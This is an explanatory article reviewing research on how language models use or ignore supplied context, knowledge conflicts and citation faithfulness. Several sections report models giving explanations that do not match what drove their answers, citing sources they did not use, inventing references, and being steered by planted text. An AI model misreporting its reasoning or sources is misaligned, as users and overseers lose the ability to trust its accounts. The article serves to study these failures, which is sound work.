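# How language models use and misuse context in their outputs

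## What context is, and how to test whether a model uses it

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given the words "The capital of Germany is", it computes how likely each item in its vocabulary is to come next. The surrounding software picks an item, adds it to the text and runs the program again. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude produce their answers this way. The probabilities depend on the model's weights and its context. The weights are billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while the model answers. They store the model's learned knowledge, which is available even when the prompt doesn't supply it. The context is all the text the model is processing at that moment, including instructions, documents, the conversation so far and what the model has already written.

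When people paste a contract into a chat and ask about the notice period, the answer might come from the contract, as they usually assume, or from what is typical of contracts. The two answers can look exactly alike, so it takes an experiment to tell them apart.

### One token at a time

The vocabulary items are tokens, which are words or parts of words. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) gives readers from psychology a short account of how the network works. The network has several dozen layers, and each layer computes an internal state (a long list of numbers) for every token position. A mechanism called attention lets the state at one position draw on the states at earlier positions, but not later ones. The network produces the next token from the final layer's state at the last position. So if a prompt presents a text and then a question, information about the text can reach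 the answer only through the positions after the text.

Putting a passage in the context makes it available to the model but doesn't guarantee that the answer will reflect it. Laubrock gave six open models German texts and asked whether a human or an AI had written each one. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal states separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers separated them poorly and often ranked them the wrong way round.

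Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, write the probability of a whole answer as a product with one factor per token:

p(Y | C, X) = p(y₁ | C, X) × p(y₂ | C, X, y₁) × p(y₃ | C, X, y₁, y₂) × …

Here C is the supplied material, X is the question, and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the answer Y. The vertical bar means "given". The weights do not appear to the right of the bar because they define p itself, but the model's own output does, from the second factor on. Once a model has written "The bridge opened in 1932", every later token depends on 1932, and a wrong guess enters the formula in the same way as a year copied from a document.

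### From base model to assistant

A base model is trained only to predict text, so it may continue a question with an answer or with more questions, as on an exam sheet. Post-training turns it into an assistant, and takes three main forms. In instruction tuning (also called supervised fine-tuning), the model learns to imitate example dialogues. In preference training, it learns from judgements of which of two responses is better. RLHF, the older method, trains a separate scoring model on those judgements and then trains the assistant to score well, while DPO trains the assistant directly on the pairs, without a scoring model. In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the model attempts problems and is rewarded when its final answer passes an automatic check, such as a comparison with the known answer to a mathematics problem.

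Many models also write out their reasoning, called chain of thought, before they answer. A thinking mode is a setting in which this reasoning is long. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models with a Think version, which generates a reasoning trace before it answers, and an Instruct version, which omits the trace and gives shorter, more direct replies. By the formula above, the written steps are context for the answer, but they may not affect it. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Jia and Mu test whether they do by corrupting one step and letting the model continue from there.

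### Use and mention

A model *uses* a piece of context if changing or removing that piece would change the output. It *mentions* the piece if the output refers to it, and it can do either without the other.

| | Mentioned | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| **Used** | The assistant takes a museum's closing time from a web page and cites the page. | The user adds "I think it's B". The model answers B for other stated reasons, and would have answered C without the remark. |
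| **Not used** | The model already knows that Berlin is Germany's capital, says so, and cites a page that happens to agree. | A report has a paragraph about parking. The answer about its budget is the same without it. |

A model can cite a page that had no effect on its answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) uses the Berlin question to discuss this problem in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches documents and puts them in the prompt. The paper defines a citation as correct if the document supports the statement, and as faithful only if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. Checking the statement against the document can't show whether a correct citation is also faithful, because the reader sees the same statement and citation either way. The presence of a citation is also weak evidence that the model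 used the source. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) found that the four larger models in its study cited claims answered from memory about as readily as claims taken from the passages.

### The test as a difference of probabilities

For a piece of context c and an output y, the test is a subtraction:

effect of c on y = p(y | context with c) − p(y | context with c altered or removed)

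Suppose a museum's page contains the sentence "On Fridays we close at 8 pm", and a user asks a model when the museum closes on Friday. With the page intact, the model gives "8 pm" a probability of 0.93. When a tester changes the time in the sentence to "9 pm", the probability of "8 pm" drops to 0.04. The effect is the size of that drop, 0.89, so the model clearly used the sentence. Deleting the sentence instead lowers the probability to 0.12, an effect of 0.81, because 8 pm is a plausible closing time for a museum. Deleting a paragraph about the café lowers it only from 0.93 to 0.92, so the model did not use that paragraph for this question, though it might well use it for a question about lunch.

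The deletion version is called leave-one-out. *Jevidence* (2026) applies it to documents, which requires one run on the full input plus one for each unit deleted. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) applies it to agents, models that act over many steps, by removing one component of the agent's history and recomputing the likelihood of what the agent did next. Because long outputs have tiny probabilities, that version averages the log probability over the tokens. Closed commercial models generally do not expose these probabilities, so a tester must run each version of the prompt many times and count how often each output appears.

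### Why the test needs an unedited control

Often the edit adds something to the context. The result with the unedited context is then the baseline to subtract, and a tester who omits it can report a large number that doesn't show whether the addition had any effect.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, copied a few words of a model's answer into another passage and counted how often the model then cited that passage. In one variant, they chose passages that the answer already cited for some other sentence, so the citation rate without the edit was necessarily 100%. After the edit, the model cited the altered passage somewhere in its answer in 79% to 90% of cases. The copied words had lowered the rate by 10 to 21 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Without the 100% baseline, the rate after the edit could be mistaken for evidence that the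 copied words strongly increased citations.

An edit can also change more than the factor being tested. A request for citations, for instance, also tends to call for a longer answer. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, therefore compared such a request with a prompt matched for length. The rates at which models invented references differed by 28.4 points (12.6 under the originally registered procedure). Length alone therefore does not explain the effect, though the size of the effect depends a good deal on the procedure.

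The opposite mistake is to leave the original information elsewhere in the context after an edit. Abbas and colleagues replaced values such as dates in retrieved passages but at first left the titles unchanged, so a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" gave the year as 2029 in its body. A model could read 2016 from the title, and the procedure would count the answer as coming from memory. Fixing this roughly halved their estimates of how often models answered from memory. The size of the edit also mattered, so a finding that a model used or didn't use its context applies only to the particular edit tested. When they moved dates by 2 to 5 years, one 7-billion-parameter model kept the original value in 4.6% of the cases they could classify, compared with 16.3% when they moved dates by 120 to 200 years.

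### Why the model's own account does not settle it

Asking a model what it relied on is not a reliable test of whether it used its context. The model generates its explanation the same way it generates any other text, with the finished answer now in its context, so it can give a plausible justification that doesn't match what produced the answer.

A model's explanations of its own behavior still have some value. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models tried to predict how a given model would behave on altered questions, and they corrected roughly a third of their mistakes when they saw the explanations of the best-performing models. But on one question about pedestrians in the same paper, a model's choice contradicted its explanation once the experimenters swapped the pedestrians' genders, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation. Jia and Mu cite an earlier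 finding that when reasoning models relied on hints, they acknowledged them less than 20% of the time.

A more convincing explanation isn't necessarily more accurate. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that when models were prompted to pick out evidence-like words before explaining themselves, their explanations became more like human ones but less faithful to what drove the decision.

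*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) scores a model's explanation of its decision by editing the prompt, then recording whether the decision changed and whether the explanation mentions the edit. The explanation counts as faithful if it mentions the edit when the decision changed, or leaves it out when the decision stayed the same. Checking the model's explanation therefore still requires running the counterfactual test.

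### What the test misses

Suppose the museum's hours appear twice in the context, on the web page and in a leaflet. With both present, the model assigns "8 pm" a probability of 0.94. Deleting either one alone lowers this to 0.93, so by the test, the model used neither. But deleting both lowers it to 0.12.

Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when more than one cause was sufficient to produce it. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses a standard example: Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it, so the bottle would still have broken if one of them had not thrown. The paper is about components inside neural networks, but the same logic applies to passages in a prompt. So does the related problem of preemption, in which one cause produces the effect and a backup would produce it only if the first were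 missing.

A language model often has the second copy in its weights, where a tester can't delete it. Trinh and colleagues point out that a passage supporting the answer can then score close to zero. They fine-tuned three open models on cybersecurity texts and compared how four attribution methods ranked the same passages before and after. Agreement between the rankings was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical. Some of that shift may come from fine-tuning itself rather than the new knowledge. But the passages were the same, so the scores evidently depend on the model's state as well as the text. A low score can mean either that the passage is irrelevant or that the model had already learned its content.

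One partial remedy is to remove pieces in groups, such as the page and the leaflet together. Another is to add pieces as well as remove them. Inserting the page alone into an empty context raises "8 pm" from 0.12 to 0.93, so the page is sufficient for the answer, though not necessary. Trinh and colleagues found real cases of this. For one model and method, the three top-ranked passages alone recovered the whole accuracy gain from the full context, but removing them eliminated only 44% of it, because the remaining passages could supply much of the same information.

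When a model already knows a fact, altering the context is a better test than deleting it. Changing "Berlin" to "Bonn" makes the document conflict with what the model learned, which forces it to choose between them. Deletion only removes support for the answer. Abbas and colleagues found that deletion scores barely separated answers drawn from the context from answers drawn from memory (0.54 to 0.67, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But they used the alteration test to decide which answers came from the context, so this result shows only that the two tests measure different things. They also acknowledge that the alteration test can miss cases where a model relies on a passage but resists an implausible edit to it.

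### Comparing a model with itself before and after training

The same subtraction can show how training changes a model's use of context if only the training varies. Comparisons between models from different developers don't meet this condition. Abbas and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B answered from memory in 15.7% of classifiable claims and Qwen2.5-7B in 8.2%. The models are nearly the same size, but they differ in their data and in every stage of their training, so nobody can attribute the gap to any one step.

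The better design runs the same test on two checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved just before and just after a training step. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) uses the open OLMo 2 family, noting that closed vendors do not release their intermediate checkpoints. Ettinger and colleagues also released checkpoints from every stage of Olmo 3. However, Olmo 3 models have only 7 or 32 billion parameters, and results at that size may not carry over to the strongest commercial models.

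The prompts have to match as well. Laubrock gave base and post-trained versions the same plain prompt, and excluded from the main comparisons any condition in which a model put less than 30% of its probability on the two permitted answers. By contrast, *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) compares a base model and its post-trained version under different protocols, and presents the comparison as descriptive only. After a failed software test, the post-trained model made a valid new edit 64% of the time, against 32% for the base model.

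Comparing a model with the one it was trained from may still not show which part of the training caused a difference. Khan and Bhuyan compared three search agents with the exact model their developers had trained them from, subtracting the base model's effect from each agent's. Each agent had been fine-tuned on retrieval data with reinforcement learning, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of fine-tuning in general, the retrieval data and reinforcement learning.

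The clearest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers train the models themselves. Laubrock fine-tuned models with and without 2,000 correctly labelled examples of human and AI news writing. Models trained with the examples judged newspaper and textbook passages better but ranked chat messages the wrong way round. The examples probably caused both changes, because the rest of the training data was the same.

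## When the prompt and the model's learned knowledge disagree

Spain beat Argentina in the final of the 2026 men's football World Cup. A model that finished training before the match has learned that Argentina are the champions, so a match report pasted into the prompt contradicts what it learned. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) use this example in *Memory vs. Context?* to explain why people usually want the model to follow the document. People don't always want that, because anyone can plant a false statement in a web page that a model will later process. The alteration test from the last section creates a knowledge conflict on purpose by changing "Berlin" to "Bonn". In the experiments below, the share of answers that follow the document ranges from 6% to 100%, and much of that variation comes from how the experimenters set up the conflict.

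### How attention looks up a fact

At the position where the next token is due, a layer of the network computes a list of numbers called a query. At every earlier position it computes another list, called a key. Where the query and a key match closely, attention copies information from that earlier position forward. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out what the queries and keys contain when a model answers questions about very simple stories. In one, Bob fills a cup with beer, then Carla fills a bottle with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the bottle contains. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the answer arrives like this:

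1. As the network processes the story, it tags each character, container and drink with an ordering ID, which encodes whether that item came first or second among its kind.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores copies of the tags for Carla and the bottle, next to the drink's own tag.
3. The question names Carla and the bottle again, and the network copies their tags to the last position. Attention matches these with the copies stored at "coffee" and brings back the drink's tag, "second".
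4. A further round of attention uses the tag "second" to find the second drink, and brings back the word "coffee" itself.

Prakash and colleagues call the copy at the last position the "pointer", the matching stored copy the "address", and the information that travels back the "payload". The ordering IDs come from an earlier paper, *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024).

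The evidence comes from transplanting internal states between stories. In a second story, Carla came first and had tea. When the experimenters took the state at the last position of that story and put it into the original story, at any layer from 34 to 52, the model answered "beer". That answer is wrong for both stories, but it follows from the steps above, because the transplanted state carried the tag "first" and the first drink in the original story was beer. Beyond layer 56, the same transplant produced "tea", so by then the state contained the word itself. The tests used 80 stories that the model answers correctly, so they don't show what happens when the lookup fails.

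Prakash and colleagues suggest that this seemingly roundabout design makes sense because a model processes a story before it gets the question. It can't predict which fact will matter, so it helps to store each one with an address that later text can match.

Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, found related addresses in smaller Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, and showed that they count facts and not names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. Questions about someone in Carol's place put the model's internal state closer to the address of the second fact in 96% to 99% of cases. Zhou writes the state after a question as a sum:

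state = offset for this context + address of the p-th fact + remainder

The address is supposed to be the same in every list, so the difference between address 2 and address 1, averaged over some lists, should also work in a list the model has never processed. Zhou added this difference to the model's state after a question about the first fact and checked whether the model answered with the second. Across all pairs of positions in lists of four, this kind of edit redirected the answer as intended in 84% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, 54% in Gemma-3-4B and 36% in Llama-3.1-8B. Random changes of the same size almost never did. The sum evidently describes Qwen better than Llama.

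This way of finding facts develops early in training. Zhou ran the same tests on checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B. After 5 billion tokens, the model's states grouped questions by the person named. By 42 billion tokens, they grouped them by order of mention, although the model still answered only half the questions correctly.

### Why position in the prompt matters

Zhou found that in lists of up to eight facts, later addresses lie closer together, which makes neighboring addresses easier to confuse. Redirecting an answer worked best when the target was the first fact, less well towards the middle, and in most lists slightly better again at the end.

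A bias towards early material also shows up in ordinary answers. Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2025), in *Lost-in-the-Later*, gave six models up to 50 short sentences from a Wikipedia article, asked them to describe the topic, and checked which sentences the responses reflected. All six drew most on the first quarter of the context and least on the last. This isn't mainly because encyclopedia articles tend to put the important things first, since shuffling the sentences shifted the results by only about 5%.

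These results are dated, since the models included GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o3. The measure also counts a fact as coming from the context even if the model wrote it from memory, which can happen with famous topics, so it tests whether an answer mentions what is in the context more than whether the model used the context. A short account also has to omit some of the text. When Tao and colleagues asked for an answer that drew evenly on all parts of the text, the later sentences appeared more often, so at least part of the effect is a default that a prompt can change.

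Position matters more when the context contradicts itself. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on conflicting evidence within the prompt and found a consistent bias towards whatever came earlier. A model may therefore favour an original error over a correction added at the end of a document.

### Conflict as a weighing of odds

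Lookup explains how "Spain" can get from the match report to the answer, but not why the model sometimes answers "Argentina" instead. One account treats the outcome as a weighing of evidence. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) sought to explain in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Real documents stay on a subject, so a model that infers the subject will predict the next words better. Xie and colleagues proposed that a model does the same with examples, inferring the hidden concept they share and continuing the text accordingly. They showed the effect in networks trained on a small synthetic dataset.

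Their paper is about examples and not about contradictory documents, but the same reasoning carries over. It comes down to Bayes' rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the ratio of the probability that the document's answer is right to the probability that the learned answer is right, based on training alone. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the document would be if its answer were right than if the learned answer were right. The posterior odds are the same ratio as the prior odds, but after taking the document into account.

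Suppose training favors Argentina over Spain by 99 to 1. The user pastes in a forum comment that is 10 times more likely to exist if Spain are the champions. A detailed match report might be 1,000 times more likely. The odds for Spain are then:

- with the comment: 1/99 × 10 = 10/99, or about 1 to 10
- with the match report: 1/99 × 1,000 = 1,000/99, or about 10 to 1

Argentina's probability is still 91% after the comment, but only 9% after the match report. The two answers are equally likely at a ratio of 99. By the last section's test, the model used the comment too, because Spain's probability rose from 1% to 9%. Someone who sees only the final answer would conclude that the model had ignored the comment.

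Some data fit Bayes' rule rather well: each independent piece of evidence should multiply the odds. In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B increasing amounts of evidence against what it had learned. At the lowest level, 49.4% of answers followed the prompt and 33.7% followed memory, a ratio of about 1.5. With eight times as much evidence, the shares were 73.5% and 17.1%, a ratio of 4.3. Each added unit of evidence multiplied the ratio by roughly 1.15 to 1.2. However, these ratios are calculated across many questions, so they aren't the odds on any single question.

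Taken literally, the account fails in several places. An exact copy of a passage adds no information, so its likelihood ratio should be 1. Yet *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) found that models followed a passage more when it was repeated, an effect comparable to adding a written explanation of why the passage was right. Bayes' rule also gives the same result regardless of the order of independent evidence, while models tend to favour what came first. Even in the synthetic experiments of Xie and colleagues, models were sensitive to the order of examples.

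The wording of the question causes a bigger problem for the Bayesian account. Fouilhé and colleagues changed only the question and kept the contradictory statement the same. For instance, they replaced "What is the capital of Poland?" with a sentence for the model to complete, "Of course, the capital of Poland is". These changes moved the rate of memorized answers by up to 95 percentage points (the paper's abstract says 80). A defender of the Bayesian account can reply that the new wording changed the prior odds, but that explanation could fit any result unless someone measures the prior odds and the likelihood ratio separately.

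A language model estimates which words are likely to come next in a text. In a reading comprehension exercise, those are likely to be whatever the passage states, true or not. So a model that repeats a false statement from the passage may have correctly inferred the type of task.

The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes how theorists have since relaxed some of the original assumptions, and *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) develops a Bayesian model for large networks. The account is most useful for keeping track of two separate quantities: how firmly training fixed the old answer and how strong the new evidence is.

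### Do models keep the learned answer or follow the document?

Two older studies seem to disagree about whether models follow the prompt or their learned knowledge. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre et al., 2021) replaced the correct answer in each passage with a wrong name, and models kept their learned answer about 47% of the time. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023) used fluent passages that argued for a wrong answer, and models followed them about 96% of the time. These figures are as reported in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), and they describe models that are now several generations old.

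Jeripity Venkata calls this a gap of 49 points, but that figure subtracts the 47% of answers that kept to memory in one study from the share that followed the document in the other. At most 53% of answers in the first study followed the document, so the difference in how often answers followed the document is still large, at least 43 points.

The proposed reconciliation is that researchers have been comparing three different situations:

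- The model gets one document and a question. What matters most is the quality of the document.
- The learned answer is already in play, typically because the model has just stated it. What matters most is how well known the fact is.
- The instructions specify which source to use, and that largely settles the matter.

Jeripity Venkata places both older studies in the first situation and attributes the gap to coherence. If someone swaps the name in a passage about a film director, the rest of the passage still describes the original director, and a model can detect the mismatch. A passage written from scratch around the wrong name has no such mismatch.

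Jeripity Venkata tested the scheme by giving five models single false sentences, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter" (it was Gus Trikonis). The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer.

| Model | Sentence alone | After the model had given its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
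| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |

When told to use only the document, all five models did so 100% of the time. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the instruction is the most powerful factor in the study. This holds for most of the models, but for DeepSeek V3, whether it had already answered made a bigger difference.

The second column also combines famous and obscure facts, for which the results differed. Once it had committed to an answer, GPT-5.5 switched to the false one for 95% of obscure facts and 71% of famous ones. (One passage in the paper gives the higher figure for famous facts, but the results table gives it for obscure ones.) Across the five models, the odds of switching fell by 31% to 40% for each one-unit rise in the logarithm of a subject's Wikipedia page views. This is roughly what the Bayesian account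 predicts, with the model's own earlier answer serving as extra evidence for what it learned. When the sentence appeared alone, most models followed it so consistently that fame could not make a difference.

### Does coherence explain the gap?

The coherence explanation has weaker support. Jeripity Venkata acknowledges that the experiments never varied the quality of the document. The results also pose a difficulty, because four of the five models accepted a bare one-line assertion, hardly a persuasive passage, at least 94% of the time at every level of fame. If coherence is the reason, the important factor must be the absence of leftover clues to the true answer, not good prose.

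Other evidence is mixed. Fouilhé and colleagues came closer to a direct test by replacing a one-line false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated the same claim. The probability of the false answer rose in all 31 models they tried, by a median of 0.19. Length alone doesn't explain the increase, because unrelated prose of similar length raised the probability in some models and lowered it in others.

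Lou and colleagues tested four small, newer open models on a benchmark of passages with swapped names. The models gave the learned answer in 33% to 47% of cases and followed the passage in 37% to 53%, so the 2021 result wasn't limited to older models.

By contrast, *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) describes an earlier experiment in which Chen and colleagues edited passages so that they no longer supported an answer. The models mostly ignored the edits and still answered with the name in the passage. Models that miss such a change seem unlikely to notice that a director's biography doesn't fit the name attached to it.

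A proper test would give the same models the same facts twice, once with a swapped name and once in a passage written from scratch. The part of the reconciliation about earlier answers and instructions is well supported, but the explanation for the gap between 47% and 96% remains a reasonable guess until someone runs that test.

It is also unclear how far these results apply to everyday use. Augenstein (2025), in the lecture *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that artificial test sets exaggerate how often models answer from learned knowledge instead of a supplied document, and that real searches rarely retrieve material that directly conflicts with that knowledge. Augenstein also reports that models were least likely to accept updates to facts that change regularly and most likely to accept changes to facts that never do,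 which is close to the opposite of what a user would want.

### What the fall of GPT-5.2 from 89.2% to 33.7% means

Jeripity Venkata also cites a result from Sun and colleagues, in which GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when a plausible passage contradicted the model. The original source reports the same numbers, but they measure something narrower than a loss of accuracy might suggest.

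Sun and colleagues first asked each model a question in several wordings and kept the question only if the model gave the same answer every time. Then they showed the model a passage, told it to rely only on its own knowledge, and had it choose among four options. They scored a choice as correct if it matched the model's earlier answer. GPT-5.2 repeated its earlier answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with it, 71.8% when the passage disagreed but was implausible, and 33.7% when the passage disagreed and was plausible. Jeripity Venkata's summary leaves out the 71.8% figure.

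So the drop shows how poorly GPT-5.2 followed an instruction to disregard a believable text, but it doesn't mean the model's answers became wrong two times in three. Questions in these datasets can have more than one acceptable answer, and the plausible passages supported one of the alternatives, so a model that switched may still have given a defensible answer.

GPT-5.2 also made the opposite error, relying on its learned knowledge when told to use only the passage. Under that instruction, it scored about 31 points lower when the passage was implausible than when the passage agreed with what the model had learned, the largest such gap among the six models in the study.

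GPT-5.5, by contrast, followed the false sentence only 6% of the time under a similar instruction in Jeripity Venkata's experiment. GPT-5.5 is a newer model, and the instruction warned that the document might contain errors. The false answers were also less believable, because the procedure drew them at random from the right category. One sentence named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the American senator Rand Paul. The implausibility of the false answers probably explains a good part of the difference, given how much better GPT-5.2 did with implausible passages.

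A model's learned knowledge can also distort research, because many researchers use models to grade other models' answers. Sun and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-4o, now an old model, graded an answer based on a passage that recommended motor oil for toothache. The answer repeated the passage faithfully, but GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous.

### Model size and post-training

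Fouilhé and colleagues found that larger models tend to favor memory, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between size and the rate of memorized answers. Some of this is trivial, because small models often haven't learned the fact at all. Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters couldn't name the author of a single book in the test, so they had no answer to set against the false one. The effect of a fact's frequency, which was clear in Jeripity Venkata's data, appeared in 17 of the 31 models and was absent in the largest, Qwen3-32B. One possible reason is that models trained on enough text store even rare facts firmly.

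Their most informative comparison is between base models and post-trained versions of the same models. In the Qwen3 family, post-training lowered the rate of memorized answers by 12.7 percentage points on average. In Ministral-3, it raised the rate by 20.9 points in the Instruct version and lowered it by 5.0 points in the Reasoning version. Post-training therefore doesn't consistently make models rely more or less on their context, and the direction of the effect depends on how the developers trained each model.

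### Why steering one attention head is unreliable

Each layer performs attention through many parallel units called heads, each with its own queries and keys. Jin and colleagues (2024) identified some heads that mainly promote the memorized answer and others that mainly promote the answer in the context. This suggested that turning down the memory heads would make the model follow the context.

According to Fouilhé and colleagues, Li and colleagues (2025) later found that a memory head can become a context head, or the reverse, when the degree of conflict changes slightly. The effect of changing several heads at once also isn't the sum of their separate effects. An intervention tuned on one set of prompts may therefore do nothing on another, or have the opposite of the intended effect.

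Lou and colleagues tried acting on the whole internal state instead. They ran each question with and without a contradictory passage, recorded the state at the last token of the prompt, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction:

direction = average state without the passage − average state with it

Adding a multiple of this direction to the state pushes the model towards memory, and subtracting it pushes towards the prompt. On passages with swapped names, adding it raised the share of memorized answers from 32.8% to 80.9% in Gemma-2-9B, but only from 46.5% to 54.6% in Qwen3-8B. The same direction improved results on tasks with retrieved documents and long conversation histories, so it isn't specific to one type of prompt. Still, neither this method nor the best one based on attention heads reliably switches the model between memory and the prompt. Using the direction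 worked better by only 1 to 4 points when pushing towards memory, and in Gemma it did slightly worse when pushing towards the prompt.

### Deprecated functions

Knowledge conflicts are common in programming because software libraries change after a model's training ends. In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) had three Llama 3 models solve Python exercises. They then repeated each exercise, adding a statement that a function in the model's solution was deprecated, meaning that its developers had withdrawn support for it. The models used the function again most of the time.

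The models with 3 and 8 billion parameters followed the prompt more often than the one with 1 billion, but on questions about capital cities in the same study, larger models followed it less. When the prompt named a replacement function, code that followed the prompt was less likely to be correct, even though the name should have made the task easier. The largest model often used both the old function and the new one in this case.

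This is another historical result, from models far smaller than the ones programmers use today. The statements were also invented, and some were hard to believe. The models complied least when told that a basic Python operator was deprecated. Basic operators are almost never deprecated, so the prior odds were heavily against the claim, and a sentence with no support was weak evidence for it.

### Learning new material from the prompt

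In all these experiments, the document competes with something the model already knows. CL-bench largely avoids this by giving a model material that its training didn't cover and setting tasks that depend on that material.

The newest version is *CL-bench Life* (2026), with 405 tasks based on group chats, personal notes, activity logs and similar records. In one task, the model has to read a long chat in which a book club keeps changing its dinner plans, then say where and when the members finally agreed to meet. GPT-5.4 solved 19.3% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 17.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 16.9%, and the average over ten models was 13.8%. Without the context, GPT-5.4 solved only 1.7%, so the models do use it.

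The scoring is strict, because a typical task has 13 criteria and a solution has to meet every one. If meeting 60% of the criteria were enough, GPT-5.4 would pass about 77% of the tasks. Depending on the model, 76% to 84% of the failed solutions misinterpreted something in the context or combined its parts wrongly, and 35% to 45% left out relevant information. Many did both. Looking up a single stated fact, as in the story of Carla's coffee, was evidently easier for the models than working out who had authority in a group or whether a later message overrode an earlier one.

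The original test, *CL-bench* (2026), has 1,899 tasks on specialized material such as unfamiliar rule systems and procedures. When it was released in February, the best model, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of them. A follow-up from July, *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026), tried twelve methods for helping models learn from the material, which gave limited gains over putting all of it in the prompt. The researchers could trace 95.5% of the requirements they checked to the task or its context, so missing information wasn't the obstacle.

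The two tests use different tasks, so GPT-5.4's lower score doesn't mean that it is worse than GPT-5.1 at learning from context. Both scores are from the first half of 2026. OpenAI has released newer models since then, which would probably score higher than 19.3%.

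## Citations and personal details that are mentioned but not used

A model can mention part of its context that did not affect its answer. This matters most with citations, because readers assume the answer came from the cited source. It also happens with personal details. Many assistants now store information about their users, and they may bring up someone's job or health when answering an unrelated question.

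### Citations chosen after the answer

A citation can be correct without being faithful, because the cited passage may support a sentence that the model wrote without relying on it. Wallat and colleagues describe one way this happens, post-rationalization, in which the model answers from learned knowledge and then finds a passage that fits.

In one example about the capital of Germany, one document gives Berlin as the capital and another praises Berlin's nightlife. A model that had already learned the answer might cite the first document because it matches that answer, which would make the citation correct but unfaithful. If the model instead cited the second document just because it contains the word "Berlin", the citation would be both incorrect and unfaithful.

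A reader who opens a cited source can see whether it supports the claim, but not whether the model used it. Automatic checks have the same limitation. Abbas and colleagues tested the standard check, in which another model judges whether the passage supports the claim. It did no better than chance at telling whether a claim came from memory or from the passages, because a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. The best of the ten other methods they compared measured how much the model's probabilities changed when the passages were present. Even that wasn't accurate enough to act on, because it mostly measures what the model already knew.

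### The planted-words test

Khan and Bhuyan approached the problem from the other side, by testing what makes a model choose one citation over another. Their test has four steps:

1. A model answers a question from five passages and ends each sentence with exactly one citation.
2. The experimenters copy four consecutive words from one of the sentences and add them to the end of a passage that the sentence didn't cite.
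3. The same model answers the question again, with the altered passage in its context.
4. The experimenters find the matching sentence in the new answer and check whether it now cites the altered passage.

One question was who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model correctly named Heath Ledger and cited a passage from the article about him. Another of the five passages summarized the plot of a Batman cartoon and didn't mention Ledger or the film. When Khan and Bhuyan added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of that passage, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon passage instead, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

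The effect is the citation rate with the planted words minus the rate without them. In the main version of the test, the rate without them is zero by design, because the model gets the same input as before and repeats its first answer, which didn't cite that passage. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open assistant model, the effect was 14.0% on Natural Questions, 9.1% on QAMPARI, 14.8% on HAGRID and 2.9% on RAGTruth. The first three datasets draw on Wikipedia and the last on other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan describe the Wikipedia result as roughly one citation in seven, which fits Natural Questions and HAGRID, but the three Wikipedia datasets together give about one in eight.

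The control matters most in the version described in the first section, where the answer already cites the altered passage for another sentence. When a citation anywhere in the answer counts, the raw rates are 79% to 90%, below the baseline of 100%. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the matching sentence, the baseline fell to almost zero and the planted words raised the rate by 10.6 to 19.7 percentage points. The effect therefore exists in this version, but it is much smaller than the raw rates suggest.

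### What a moved citation shows

This result is harder to interpret because the planted passage now contains part of the claim. In the Ledger example, a passage about the Joker ends with "Heath Ledger plays the", so it comes close to supporting the answer. The prompt also told the model to answer only from the passages, and a model that cites matching words is arguably following that instruction. Khan and Bhuyan raise this objection but haven't checked by hand how many cases it covers. Still, a much better source was available each time, and four copied words were enough to make the model cite the planted passage instead.

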